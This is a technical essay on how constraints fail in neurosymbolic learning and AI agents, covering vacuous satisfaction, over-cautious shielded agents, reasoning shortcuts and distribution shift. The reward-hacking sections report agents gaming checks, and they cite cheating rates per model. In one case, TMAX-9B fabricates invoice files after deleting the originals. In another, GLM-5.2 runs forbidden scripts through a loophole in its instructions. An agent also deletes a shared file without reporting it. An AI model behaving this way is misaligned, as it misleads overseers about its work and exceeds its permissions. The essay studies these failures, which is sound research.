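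However, the vacuous solution still has zero loss. Li and colleagues prove that once the weights converge, the loss of an "or" equals the lower of the losses of its two halves, and a network that never detects a rotated 9 reduces that loss to zero. The remedy therefore depends on training reaching the intended solution before the vacuous one.

In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) report a similar test in which it did not. They compared several existing methods with their own method, MatLP, which encodes rules as matrices. The table gives the results for test images of a 6.

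| Method | Rotated image not read as 9 (2024) | Recognised as 6 (2024) | Rotated image not read as 9 (2026) | Recognised as 6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4% | 0% | 33.0% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 97.0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 78.0% | 0% | 93.7% | 0% |
| Logic tensor network | – | – | 99.6% | 7.8% |
| Weighted clauses (Li and colleagues) | 49.7% | 97.7% | 96.9% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | – | – | 35.0% | 97.7% |
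| MatLP | – | – | 77.7% | 92.3% |

With weighted clauses, recognition of the sixes went from nearly all to none. Takemura and Inoue trained on 10,000 examples with only five passes, which may have been too few for the weights to settle. MatLP was also less reliable when they hid the nines instead of the sixes. It recognised 65.6% of the nines, compared with 96.2% for DeepStochLog, which combines networks with probabilistic grammars.

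MatLP turns the rule into a ban. An extra variable becomes true if the network classifies the rotated image as a 9 but does not classify the original as a 6, and training pushes that variable towards false. Takemura and Inoue attribute the result partly to the one-to-one link between network outputs and logical variables. But NeurASP has the same kind of link and recognised no sixes, while DeepStochLog succeeded without it, so they conclude that how training searches for a solution also matters. If p is the network's output for 9 on the rotated image and q is its output for 6 on the original, MatLP computes the violation as p − q whenever p is larger than q. The ban itself does not favour the intended solution, because lowering p reduces the violation exactly as much as raising q.

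Engineers can at least detect vacuous satisfaction by measuring a rule's condition and conclusion separately on labelled cases where the condition holds. The overall satisfaction rate does not reveal it. In the 2024 experiment, that rate was 97.0% with semantic loss and 98.9% with weighted clauses, although one network recognised no sixes and the other nearly all of them. Overall accuracy is not much more helpful, because about nine in ten test digits are not sixes.

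Engineers can also treat the pedestrian output, the "if" part of the rule, as fixed when they compute the gradient of the constraint, so that the rule adjusts only the stop output. The disadvantage is that the network can no longer use the rule to learn from a "go" label that there was no pedestrian.

### Valid records with false contents

A token mask guarantees the form of a record but does not compare its contents with the source. Suppose a company uses a language model to read invoices, and one invoice lists two items at 40 and 35, tax of 15 and a total of 90. The schema asks for a list of item prices and a total. The model writes

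`{"items": [40, 35], "total": 90}`

Every number in the record is correct. The developer, worried about misread digits, then adds a check that the items add up to the total. The record fails the check, and on the second attempt the model writes a total of 75. The new record satisfies both the schema and the check, but the company pays too little. The missing tax was visible in the first record because the items didn't add up to the total, but the new record looks complete.

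Required fields can lead more directly to false output. If a stain covers the invoice date and the schema requires a date, the mask prevents the model from reporting that the date is unreadable, so the model has to output a date anyway. Allowing empty values solves this, but a model can then satisfy the schema by leaving every field empty, which is vacuous satisfaction again.

*Tmax* (2026) describes a real case of an invoice table with no connection to its source. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train TMAX-9B, a model that works through a computer's command line. One test task was to sort financial documents and extract the invoice amounts into a table. The model accidentally deleted the original documents, then created placeholder files under the same names and typed the table by hand. The model wrote in its reasoning that the test probably checked only the final state of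 the files, and continued, "I'll manually create the final correct state." In this case, the attempt failed the test and scored zero.

### Agents that stay safe by doing nothing

A shield can make doing nothing the best policy. In the earlier example, an agent has a 2% chance of falling on each of ten slippery squares. Suppose it receives 1 for reaching the far side and −1 for falling, the rewards Pranger and Könighofer used for their path beside lava. Crossing then earns an average of 0.817 − 0.183 = 0.634, so an unshielded agent should learn to cross.

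A shield that limits the risk to 5% for the whole run lets the agent enter only two squares, so it can never collect the reward. Each square it enters only adds a chance of falling. The expected return is −0.02 for entering one square, −0.04 for entering two, and 0 for staying put. An agent that learns perfectly will therefore stay put, satisfying the constraint in every run but never attempting the task.

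This can happen even if the shield interferes as little as possible. Heck and colleagues note that a shield that never blocks a safe agent may still block most actions. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2019) said that shields at the time dealt only with safety and disregarded liveness, the requirement that an agent eventually achieves something. It listed this underlying gap as future work. Robots have the same problem when a filter adjusts their movements without looking ahead. According to *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025), all such filters can leave a robot trapped behind obstacles, safe but unable to follow its planned route.

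Stopping a robot may not even be safe. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that spills a hot drink when it brakes abruptly and one that loses its balance when it freezes. A shield for such a robot needs a fallback action that designers have checked as carefully as the actions it replaces.

Penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing. *HASARD* (2025) tested agents that learn from images in game environments, including versions where a violation destroys most of the agent's progress. Agents trained with two methods that penalise violations became so cautious that they earned almost no reward. In one environment, though, an agent trained with one of these methods learned to climb down a cave without ever falling.

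A shielded agent does much better when the shield leaves a usable route and the reward makes that route worth taking. Pranger and Könighofer also trained a shielded agent to reach a goal while an adversary tried to catch it. The agent learned to reach the goal quickly because the shield already kept it out of the adversary's reach, so training could focus on the task. In a game of collecting apples without colliding, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a very strict shield stopped the agent from collecting apples whenever there was a slight risk of collision. The agent with this shield did slightly worse than one with a looser shield, but both did better during training than an agent without a shield.

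The training method can help as well. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) require each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible reduction in violations, which leaves room to improve the reward. They prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version converges to the best of the policies that have no violations. If doing nothing is the only such policy, the idealised version still converges to doing nothing.

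### How often AI agents game a check

Researchers call this behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines it as using shortcuts that satisfy the formal requirements of a task while violating its intended objective. In most current measurements, the formal requirement is a constraint in a formal language, namely a program that tests the agent's finished work once.

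In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end of the 20-model ranking, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026).

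These figures are quite uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts agents that cross a boundary they should respect, so its figures cover more than passing a check by a shortcut. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to find cheating in its tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because detection can miss cases.

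How much agents cheat also depends on opportunity. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) told three models to look for shortcuts in 1,860 command-line tasks and found at least one shortcut in 409 (22%). Because the models were instructed to cheat, this figure measures how many checks have gaps, not how often agents exploit those gaps unprompted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents only that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, with no teammates' work to copy, 33% cheated.

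### Adding constraints to close the gaps

Engineers can add a constraint for every gap they find, and this can work when the possible failures have a common form. *The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding* (2025) describes warehouse robots with a rule that stops a robot if another one occupies the space ahead. When several robots form a ring, each waiting for the next, the rule stops all of them. The planner looks only one step ahead, so it repeats the same orders indefinitely. The designers added a search for such rings, which gets some of the robots moving again. The improved planner avoids all collisions and delivers every item in a finite number of steps.

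Even then, the constraints may permit an unwanted result. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2025) describes an ambulance robot and a delivery robot meeting at an intersection. Either could go first without a collision or a deadlock, but the ambulance should. A right-of-way rule would exclude the other order.

Closing gaps is harder when an agent searches for whatever scores best. Suppose honest work passes a test 60% of the time, copying a leaked solution passes 100%, and writing code that recognises the test cases passes 95%. If the designers ban copying, recognising the test cases becomes the best option, so honest work scores best only after they ban both. The designers can stop if they find every shortcut that scores higher than honest work, but a more capable agent may find shortcuts they missed. Honest work is also less likely to pass on harder tasks, so more shortcuts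 score higher than it does.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured how much a ban helps as it becomes more specific. The researchers added an "admin" folder containing the solution and the tests to 89 command-line tasks, and recorded whether agents opened those files. The instructions ranged from no warning to a ban on reading the folder's contents.

| Runs with a recorded hack | No warning | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid any information leak | Do not access solutions or tests | Do not read "admin" |
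|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Specific bans nearly eliminated the behaviour in four of the five models. But engineers can write such a ban only if they already know about the shortcut, so Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic condition. Agents also hacked more on harder tasks.

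The wording of the most specific ban also left a gap. In one run, GLM-5.2 had already executed the scripts in the folder when it noted in its reasoning that the instruction prohibited reading their content but did not mention running them. These instructions are soft constraints. A hard constraint would deny the agent access to the folder, which would stop it from reading or running the files but would not block shortcuts elsewhere. Roth and colleagues could detect only the two shortcuts they had planted.

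Rejecting work that exploits a gap in a constraint may not discourage further attempts. In Vaid's experiments, most agents that saw a teammate's cheat copied it even when it was labeled "rejected".

Each new constraint also rules out some outputs, and eventually none of those still permitted may complete the task. Suppose engineers want to prevent the car from staying parked, so they require it to cover 12 kilometres within 30 minutes, at no more than 30 kilometres an hour. Driving takes at least 24 minutes, which leaves at most six for stops. If pedestrians and red lights require eight minutes of stops, the car cannot make them all and still satisfy the constraints.

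But the stopping rule refers to the network's own outputs, so a car that detects fewer pedestrians can still satisfy the formula. When the car must not stop, the only permitted assignment is "no pedestrian, no red light, go", which has a probability of 0.108. Lowering the pedestrian output still raises the probability of satisfaction by 0.54 per unit, but raising the stop output, which used to increase it by 0.82 per unit, now reduces it by 0.18. The constraint meant to keep the car from doing nothing has therefore removed stopping, the main alternative to missing pedestrians.

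In the ImpossibleBench benchmark, the tests contradict the written specification, so an agent can pass only by violating the specification. All four of the models that Roth and colleagues ran on it did so in 78% to 100% of the tasks. Designers can avoid forcing an agent to choose between conflicting requirements by deciding beforehand which one it may violate. In multi-robot navigation, for example, safety is often a hard constraint and progress a soft one.

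Training may miss the intended solution even when the constraints rule out all others. Takemura and Inoue trained networks to read digits from 0 to 4 using only a few sums. The first four sums allowed three readings of the digits. A fifth, 0 + 2 = 2, fixed the value of 2 and, through the other sums, the values of 3 and 4. Adding it raised NeurASP's accuracy from 41.1% to 97.4% and MatLP's from 41.1% to 68.3%, but semantic loss and the logic tensor network stayed at 19.1%. With two more sums, MatLP reached 99.5% and semantic loss 27.1%, while the logic tensor network did not improve.

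### Distinguishing a gap from a mistake

A network may miss a pedestrian because of glare, which is an ordinary mistake, or because missing pedestrians lowers its training loss, which exposes a gap in the constraint. The two can look identical in a single image, so engineers need to compare results from training with and without the constraint. In the 2024 digit experiment, the network trained without the rule failed to read 27.4% of the rotated sixes as nines, because of ordinary mistakes or unclear handwriting. Adding the rule through semantic loss raised this failure rate to 97.0%.

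A single run can include both a mistake and output made to satisfy the test. TMAX-9B deleted the invoices by mistake, which did not help it pass. Its placeholder files and handwritten table reproduced what it predicted the test would check.

Other cases are harder to classify. In a Gray Swan scenario described by Faisal, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. It may have overlooked the other team, or it may have deleted the file because that was an easy way to free a lot of space. Repeating the task with a small file in use and a large unused one would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent then left the small file alone, it more likely deleted the original file to gain space.

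Engineers can reasonably use a measured rate of ordinary mistakes to predict the rate on similar inputs. The rate at which agents exploit gaps is harder to predict because it also depends on which gaps are available and how much the agents gain by using them. For example, the four models that broke the specification in at least 78% of ImpossibleBench tasks cheated in at most 2% of cases on EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking. More training data can reduce ordinary mistakes, but more training against a check with a gap may teach the network to exploit the gap more reliably.

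## Constraints whose symbols stand for the wrong things

A reasoning shortcut occurs when the network learns the wrong meanings for the symbols but still satisfies the constraint and predicts the correct labels in training. A constraint can also fail its purpose when every symbol has its intended meaning.

Reasoning shortcuts differ from vacuous satisfaction, as the car example shows. A network that satisfies the braking rule vacuously misses the pedestrian, so the rule no longer requires a stop. A network with a reasoning shortcut responds to the pedestrian but outputs "red light", and the car stops as it should. Takemura and Inoue treat these as separate problems because a shortcut's logical inference is sound and only its concepts are wrong. Shortcuts are also harder to notice. In the digit experiment, labelled sixes exposed the vacuous network, but a record of when the car stops cannot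 reveal a shortcut, because every decision to stop or keep going is correct.

### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Shortcuts arise when engineers have labels for the final decision but not for the concepts behind it. A recorded drive shows when the driver stopped, but someone has to mark every pedestrian and traffic light by hand. In the driving example of Marconato and colleagues, a network estimates the concepts from a camera image, and a symbolic layer applies the rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light" to reach the decision. Training corrects the network only when that decision is wrong.

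Suppose the network learns to output "red light" for red lights and pedestrians alike, and never outputs "pedestrian". All its decisions are still correct. Engineers then reuse it in an ambulance, with a new rule that lets the vehicle pass a red light in an emergency if no pedestrian is on the road. When someone steps in front of the ambulance, the network outputs "emergency, red light, no pedestrian", so the rule permits "go" and the ambulance hits the person.

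The new rule is sensible and the decision satisfies it, so a hard output layer would not intervene. The wrong meaning was there from the start, but it did not affect the car's behaviour under the old rule. It would already have led the system to give the wrong explanation, a red light, whenever the car stopped for a pedestrian.

### Wrong digits with the right sums

The same thing can happen in arithmetic. Suppose a network learns from two pairs of handwritten digits, a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. The sums would still match the labels, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

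If the network can read each kind of digit as any number from 0 to 9, ten ordered pairs add up to 9 and six add up to 5. That makes 10 × 6 = 60 readings that fit the labels, of which one is right. Marconato and colleagues discuss several ways to narrow the choice. Applied to this example, each of them leaves the following number of readings:

| Training requirement | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
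| The two sums | 60 |
| The two sums, and different digits must get different readings | 36 |
| The two sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The two sums and the two products | 4 |
| The two sums, plus 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 | 1 |

The last row leaves only the correct reading because a pair of fives with the label 10 fixes the reading of 5, and the other sums then fix 4, 3 and 2 in turn. Adding products still allows a wrong reading, because swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 changes neither the sums nor the products. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly state that adding products also leaves only the correct one.

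### Counting the shortcuts

The rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" treats its two symbols alike, so swapping their meanings never changes a decision. No number of stop-and-go labels can reveal the swap, even if the labels are free of errors and the data include every combination of pedestrians and lights.

Marconato and colleagues count the shortcuts in a task with the formula

number of shortcuts = Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1

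Here g is the true combination of concepts in an image, and β is the rule that turns a combination into a label. A mapping α replaces each true combination with the one the network outputs. The bracket equals 1 if the mapping gives the correct label for every combination in the data and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all mappings the network could learn, and subtracting 1 at the end excludes the correct mapping.

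Pedestrians and red lights can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. Only "neither" leads to "go", so the network has to identify it correctly. The other three all lead to "stop", so the network can map each of them to any of the three and still produce the right label. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts. In general, M combinations that share a label multiply the number of mappings by M to the power M, so the count grows very fast as M increases.

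The count depends on the rule, the training data, the loss and the network. In the digit table, adding products changes the rule and adding sums changes the data. Requiring different readings for different digits has roughly the same effect as a reconstruction loss, which penalises a network if a second network cannot redraw the image from the symbols. If the first network read both 2 and 5 as 4, the second would lack the information to draw the right digit.

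The network's design determines which mappings are possible. Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, point out that a network could read every pair of digits that sums to 10 as "8, 2" without learning any digits. It can do this only if it processes both images together. If the label is whether two binary digits are the same or different, a network that processes both images together has 15 possible shortcuts, while one that processes each image separately in the same way has one, which is to swap 0 and 1.

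Separate processing is harder to arrange for the car. No shortcut would remain if the pedestrian output could respond only to pedestrians and the red-light output only to red lights, but the network would then already be able to tell the two apart, which is what it is supposed to learn.

This count is the same for semantic loss, logic tensor networks and an exact probabilistic layer. All three agree with ordinary logic when the concepts are exactly true or false, so they allow the same shortcuts of this kind.

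### When correct labels guarantee correct meanings

If the count is zero, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right meanings. The proof assumes unlimited data, a rule that gives each combination of concepts exactly one label, and images that fully determine the true concepts. An image in which glare hides a pedestrian would violate the last assumption. The proof also requires that splitting probability between combinations with different labels leaves a network less sure of any label than committing to one of those combinations. Semantic loss and exact probabilistic layers meet this condition, while logic tensor networks meet it only with suitable operators.

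A second result covers networks that read each of k images separately with the same function and have limited data. They can learn the right meanings if k copies of one concept never give the same label as k copies of another. Addition meets this condition, because two zeros give 0, two ones give 2, and so on up to 18. "Same or different" does not, because two zeros and two ones both give "same". Van Krieken and colleagues' networks often learned swapped digits on this task.

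Even when the test is passed, a small label error can accompany a larger concept error. For pairs of images, the bound on the concept error grows with the square root of the label error. In the worst case, misreading a digit affects the label only when both images show that digit. If the digit makes up 10% of the images, this happens in only 1% of random pairs.

Training does not produce every confusion that a rule permits. In *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, Xu (2026) trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits, with ten runs per task. All 94 cases of wrong digits with a correct answer occurred where the product was zero, since one zero allows the other digit to be anything. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of zero, all such cases involved 7 instead. The networks could also have confused digits undetected at twelve other answers, but they never did.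 Many of the 94 cases may be ordinary misreadings that the label could not reveal, because random errors at the networks' own error rates would have produced 6.2 cases per run, compared with the 9.4 observed.

### Searching for shortcuts and repairing the constraints

Engineers can check a set of constraints for shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the meanings of the outputs as unknowns to solve for. In their simplest example, four outputs must stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, one each. The first and last must add up to 3, and so must the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy these constraints, but only 0, 1, 2, 3 is intended. Learning that the first output means 0 leaves two assignments, and also learning that the second means 1 leaves only the intended one.

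One test for shortcuts is to check whether every swap of two meanings breaks a constraint. Takemura and colleagues prove that when each output has its own meaning, every task without shortcuts passes this test, but some tasks with shortcuts also pass. For example, suppose three outputs must follow one another in the cycle 0, 1, 2, 0. Swapping any two of the values in 0, 1, 2 breaks the order, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy the constraint.

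Deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single alternative assignment shows that a task has a shortcut and is quick to check, but confirming that none exists is as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like counting a formula's satisfying assignments. These results describe the worst case, but a solver took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmark tasks, though it stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts, a limit it reached on both driving tasks.

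Takemura and colleagues' repair procedure takes one shortcut at a time, picks an output that has the wrong meaning under that shortcut, and adds a constraint that fixes the output's meaning. It repeats this until no shortcuts remain. The four digit tasks needed only one or two added constraints. A task with coloured shapes needed eight and a driving task needed 21, one for each output in both cases. On the other two tasks, shortcuts still remained after 100 rounds.

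The results are less certain for driving and shapes than for digits. The researchers represented these tasks with only two to eight artificial examples, so complete data might leave fewer shortcuts. Xu also objects that the framework gives all outputs the same list of possible meanings, which does not suit a task that mixes colours with shapes or uses separate yes-or-no detectors. The counts therefore depend partly on how the researchers translated each task.

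A repair also takes more work than adding a line of logic, because a network cannot learn from a formula what a pedestrian looks like. To enforce the constraint "this output means pedestrian", engineers need labelled images, and on the driving task they would need them for every concept.

### Labels, extra tasks and prototypes

Labelling the concepts directly is the most dependable remedy but usually the most expensive. In the worst case, engineers would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong.

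Sometimes an extra rule can replace labels. If engineers add the rule "a light is never red and green at once", a network that outputs "red light" when it sees a pedestrian will violate the rule in scenes that also contain a green light. This works only if the training data contain such scenes. It can't work in the digit example, because any change to the rule would make the task something other than addition. Training on a second task, such as multiplication, avoids this problem but requires labels for that task.

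*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) presents a method designed to use very few labels. It turns each image into a list of numbers and represents each concept by a prototype, the average of the lists for its labelled examples. The closer a new image's list is to a prototype, the higher the probability the method assigns to that concept. Unlabelled images still train the network through the constraint, but the prototypes tie each symbol to labelled examples.

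They tested it on pairs of digits labelled only with their sums, and left many pairs out of the training data. For the prototypes, they labelled one image of each digit. The table gives F1 scores, out of 100, for recognising the individual digits.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reconstruction | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Reward for using all digits | 1 | 1 | 55 |
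| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| The previous three combined | 98 | 35 | 95 |
| Prototypes | 96 | 98 | 95 |

Reconstruction alone had almost no effect. This fits the theory, since reconstruction rules out merged digits but not swapped ones. It would also be hard to use for driving, because redrawing a street scene requires far more information than a list of concepts provides.

Prototypes were much less effective on real driving images. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 images with 21 concepts each, and the F1 score rose only from 8 to 16, with large variation between runs. The network learned to separate more concepts, as a measure of how much it merged them fell from 0.82 to 0.35, but it still often gave them the wrong names. The theoretical guarantee for prototypes assumes that images of the same concept form a distinct cluster, which is plausible for a single digit but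 much less so for a pedestrian in a crowded street.

The labelled examples also need to cover every concept. In a task with coloured shapes, the DeepProbLog version scored 94 when every concept had an example, 65 when one had none and 42 when two had none.

Galván-López and colleagues combined prototypes with a stored list of assignments that satisfy the constraint, so their method doesn't need a new loss for each task. With one labelled image per digit, it read 96% of digits correctly, compared with 27% for an earlier method that searched the permitted assignments without labelled examples. They tested it only on simple artificial tasks. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) proposes making some readings more probable than others during training, without forbidding any, based on general knowledge about how concepts relate.

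### Reporting uncertainty about meanings

When engineers cannot remove a shortcut, they can try to make the network's probabilities reflect uncertainty about which meaning is right. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as equal probability for all the concept assignments that cannot be distinguished using the data. A network with independent outputs generally cannot represent this distribution, for the reason van Krieken and colleagues gave in their criticism of semantic loss.

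The bears method trains several networks, typically five to ten, and rewards them for learning different meanings while still predicting the labels correctly. One network might call pedestrians "red lights" while another calls red lights "pedestrians". Averaging their outputs gives low confidence for these two concepts, but "green light" keeps high confidence because the networks agree on it. NeSyDM achieves a similar effect with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, and it matched or beat bears in tests of confidence.

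Neither method corrects the meanings, but the uncertainty is useful. An ambulance that would normally pass a red light could stop if its networks disagreed about whether the object ahead was a red light or a pedestrian. Engineers could also label the concepts with the lowest confidence first. Marconato and colleagues report that this works better than choosing concepts by an ordinary network's confidence. The methods require training several networks or a more complex one. Even when the networks agree, they may all have learned the same wrong meaning.

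### Taking the meanings from a pretrained model

Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* that engineers should stop training networks through rules. They propose using a foundation model, a large model already trained on broad internet data, to identify the symbols, and passing them to an ordinary program. Since this approach does not use the program's answers to train the network, it cannot reward the network for choosing wrong symbols that lead to the right answer.

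The comparison covered five tasks. Prompted models were more accurate than trained systems on questions about family relationships and about scenes with simple objects. They were less accurate on handwritten sums, handwritten formulas and plant identification, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

Accuracy is misleading here, however. Stein and colleagues examined cases where the trained system answered correctly and the prompted one did not. The trained system had identified the correct symbols in none of these cases for family relationships, 14% for object scenes and 16% for plants. In the rest, it had identified wrong symbols that happened to produce the right answer.

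The plant result is weaker than it looks because the human judges, who rejected about 60% of the trained system's descriptions of leaf edges and shapes, often disagreed with one another. On texture, their agreement was barely better than chance. Some of these errors also differ from the reasoning shortcuts in the car example, which can occur even with a perfect rule. If the program is faulty, a system may need false symbols to reach the right answer.

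The proposal is plausible because a model trained on huge numbers of captioned images has been exposed to "pedestrian" and "red light" in many contexts where confusing them would matter. This training works like concept labels and extra tasks combined. Stein and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so their accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do.

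But broad training is only evidence that a model's symbols have the correct meanings. Marconato and colleagues cite findings that foundation models can misidentify even basic visual concepts, and the current vision-language models in *Seeking in Space* gave contradictory answers about which side of a person an object was on. If engineers fine-tuned such a model using only stop-and-go labels, the rule would again not require it to distinguish pedestrians from red lights. A foundation model is therefore a good starting point, especially for common objects, but engineers still need to test its symbols against labelled images from the intended setting.

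### Proofs about symbols and proofs about pedestrians

Formal verification also depends on symbols standing for the right things. Suppose engineers prove, for every possible image, that the ambulance never drives on when its network outputs "pedestrian", even in an emergency. If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, which the ambulance may pass in an emergency, the ambulance can still hit people even though the proof is correct.

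Proving a statement about actual pedestrians requires a second premise, that the network outputs "pedestrian" whenever a pedestrian is present. This premise doesn't follow from the rule, so engineers have to estimate how often it holds, using images in which people have marked the pedestrians. If the network detects 99 out of 100 pedestrians, the proof covers the ambulance's behaviour towards only those 99.

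## Constraint satisfaction when the inputs change

A proof that a hard output layer satisfies its constraints holds for every input, but engineers know a network's accuracy only for inputs like those in its test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it receives in use, as when a network trained on summer images is used in fog. It affects the satisfaction rate, the accuracy of the final label and the correctness of the symbols differently.

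Suppose the car's network receives 1,000 summer images and 1,000 foggy ones, each with a pedestrian. It detects 990 of the pedestrians in summer. In fog it detects 700, mislabels 200 as red lights and misses 100. A hard layer keeps these outputs and sets "stop" to yes whenever the network outputs "pedestrian" or "red light", so the braking rule holds in all 2,000 images. But in fog, the car stops for only 900 pedestrians if nothing else makes it stop, and the "pedestrian" symbol is correct in only 700 images.

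The satisfaction rate stays at 100% because the proof covers every list of numbers the network could output, whatever the image. The other two quantities depend on how the network interprets the image, which the layer does not check. A shield's guarantee is weaker because it assumes an accurate model of the environment.

A soft constraint protects none of the three, because it acts only during training. Suppose the rule is that the network must output "stop" whenever it detects a pedestrian. In fog, a network without the symbolic layer might detect 700 pedestrians and output "stop" for only 640 of them, breaking the rule 60 times. Its satisfaction rate can even rise as its detection gets worse, because the rule counts as satisfied whenever the network detects no pedestrian, even if one is there.

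### Sudokus with fewer clues

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that a network solving problems with hard constraints should work with a symbolic checker or solver. They limit the argument to cases where engineers can write the constraints down, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, and where violations have serious consequences. In their subtitle, they make the stronger claim that certified correctness "requires symbolic integration". They call an answer certified if that particular answer has passed a symbolic check.

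The test case is Sudoku, in which every row, column and 3×3 box of a 9×9 grid must contain each digit once. Puzzles with fewer clues tend to be harder, but the rules stay the same, so researchers can change the inputs without changing the task. A proper puzzle has exactly one solution, so any completed grid that keeps the clues and obeys the rules is correct. This is convenient but unusual. On CASPER's large maps, by contrast, most of the valid routes were not optimal.

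The results for neural solvers come from *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), which introduced the AKOrN solver. The Sudoku boards used for training had 31 to 42 clues, and the harder test boards had 17 to 34.

| Boards solved (%) | 31–42 clues | 17–34 clues |
|---|---|---|
| SATNet | 98.3 | 3.2 |
| Recurrent relational network | 99.8 | 28.6 |
| IRED | 99.4 | 62.1 |
| AKOrN | 100 | 89.5 |

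For each puzzle, AKOrN updated its internal state for 128 steps from each of 4,096 random starting points, then kept the answer whose final state had the lowest "energy", a score that tends to be low for correct boards. With a single starting point, it solved about 52% of the harder boards.

Kong and colleagues report that AKOrN's violation rate levels off at about 10.5% even with all this computation. They say the figure comes from their own preregistered protocol, but they describe no separate run, and it equals the error rate AKOrN's developers had already published for the same settings. They add that extra computation raises average accuracy but does not help a user tell whether a particular answer is right.

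AKOrN has been contrasted with NeurASP, in which a network recognises the digits in a picture of a Sudoku board and a logic solver fills in the rest. NeurASP satisfies every constraint "given perceived inputs", and its network needed only 25 training boards. The recurrent relational network needed 216,000 examples and, according to Kong and colleagues, its performance still collapsed on harder boards.

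That comparison is weaker than it looks. Kong and colleagues write that the relational network had to learn to interpret images as well as learn the rules, but Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) note in *NeurASP* that it received the digits as text. The network's two results also appear to come from different training runs. It reached 96.6% with its developers' dataset of 216,000 examples, which has boards with 17 to 34 clues, while the 28.6% in the table is for a version trained on easier boards. Training on a wider range of puzzles therefore seems to have removed most of the problem.

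Kong and colleagues also propose a general design in which a network produces an answer and a checker tests it and reports specific conflicts, such as two 5s in the same row. The network then tries again. If it keeps failing, an exact solver takes over. If the checker and solver are correct, no answer that violates the constraints can reach the user.

On Sudoku, however, the network adds nothing to this design once the digits are known. The paper reports that a neural suggestion takes about 10 milliseconds and that the solver Tdoku takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest puzzles, so calling the solver directly would be over 200 times faster. The design makes more sense for problems where exact solving is slow. In another of the paper's examples, planning delivery routes with time windows, repeated refinement cut the share of infeasible routes from 38.22% to 0.03%. The remaining 0.03% would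 still need a final check and a fallback.

### What "given perceived inputs" leaves out

The condition leaves out every error in recognising the digits. Yang and colleagues measured how often NeurASP identified all 81 cells of a board correctly, including the empty ones. With 15 training boards, the network alone did so on 15% of test boards, and the solver raised this to 71% by rejecting readings that had no solution. The final answers were also correct on 71% of boards. On the other 29%, the solver had the wrong clues, so even a grid that obeyed every rule solved a different puzzle.

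With 25 training boards, both figures reached 100%. But the training pictures came from a single puzzle generator, and even a low error rate per cell can make many boards wrong. If a network identifies each cell with 99% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets a whole board right only 44% of the time.

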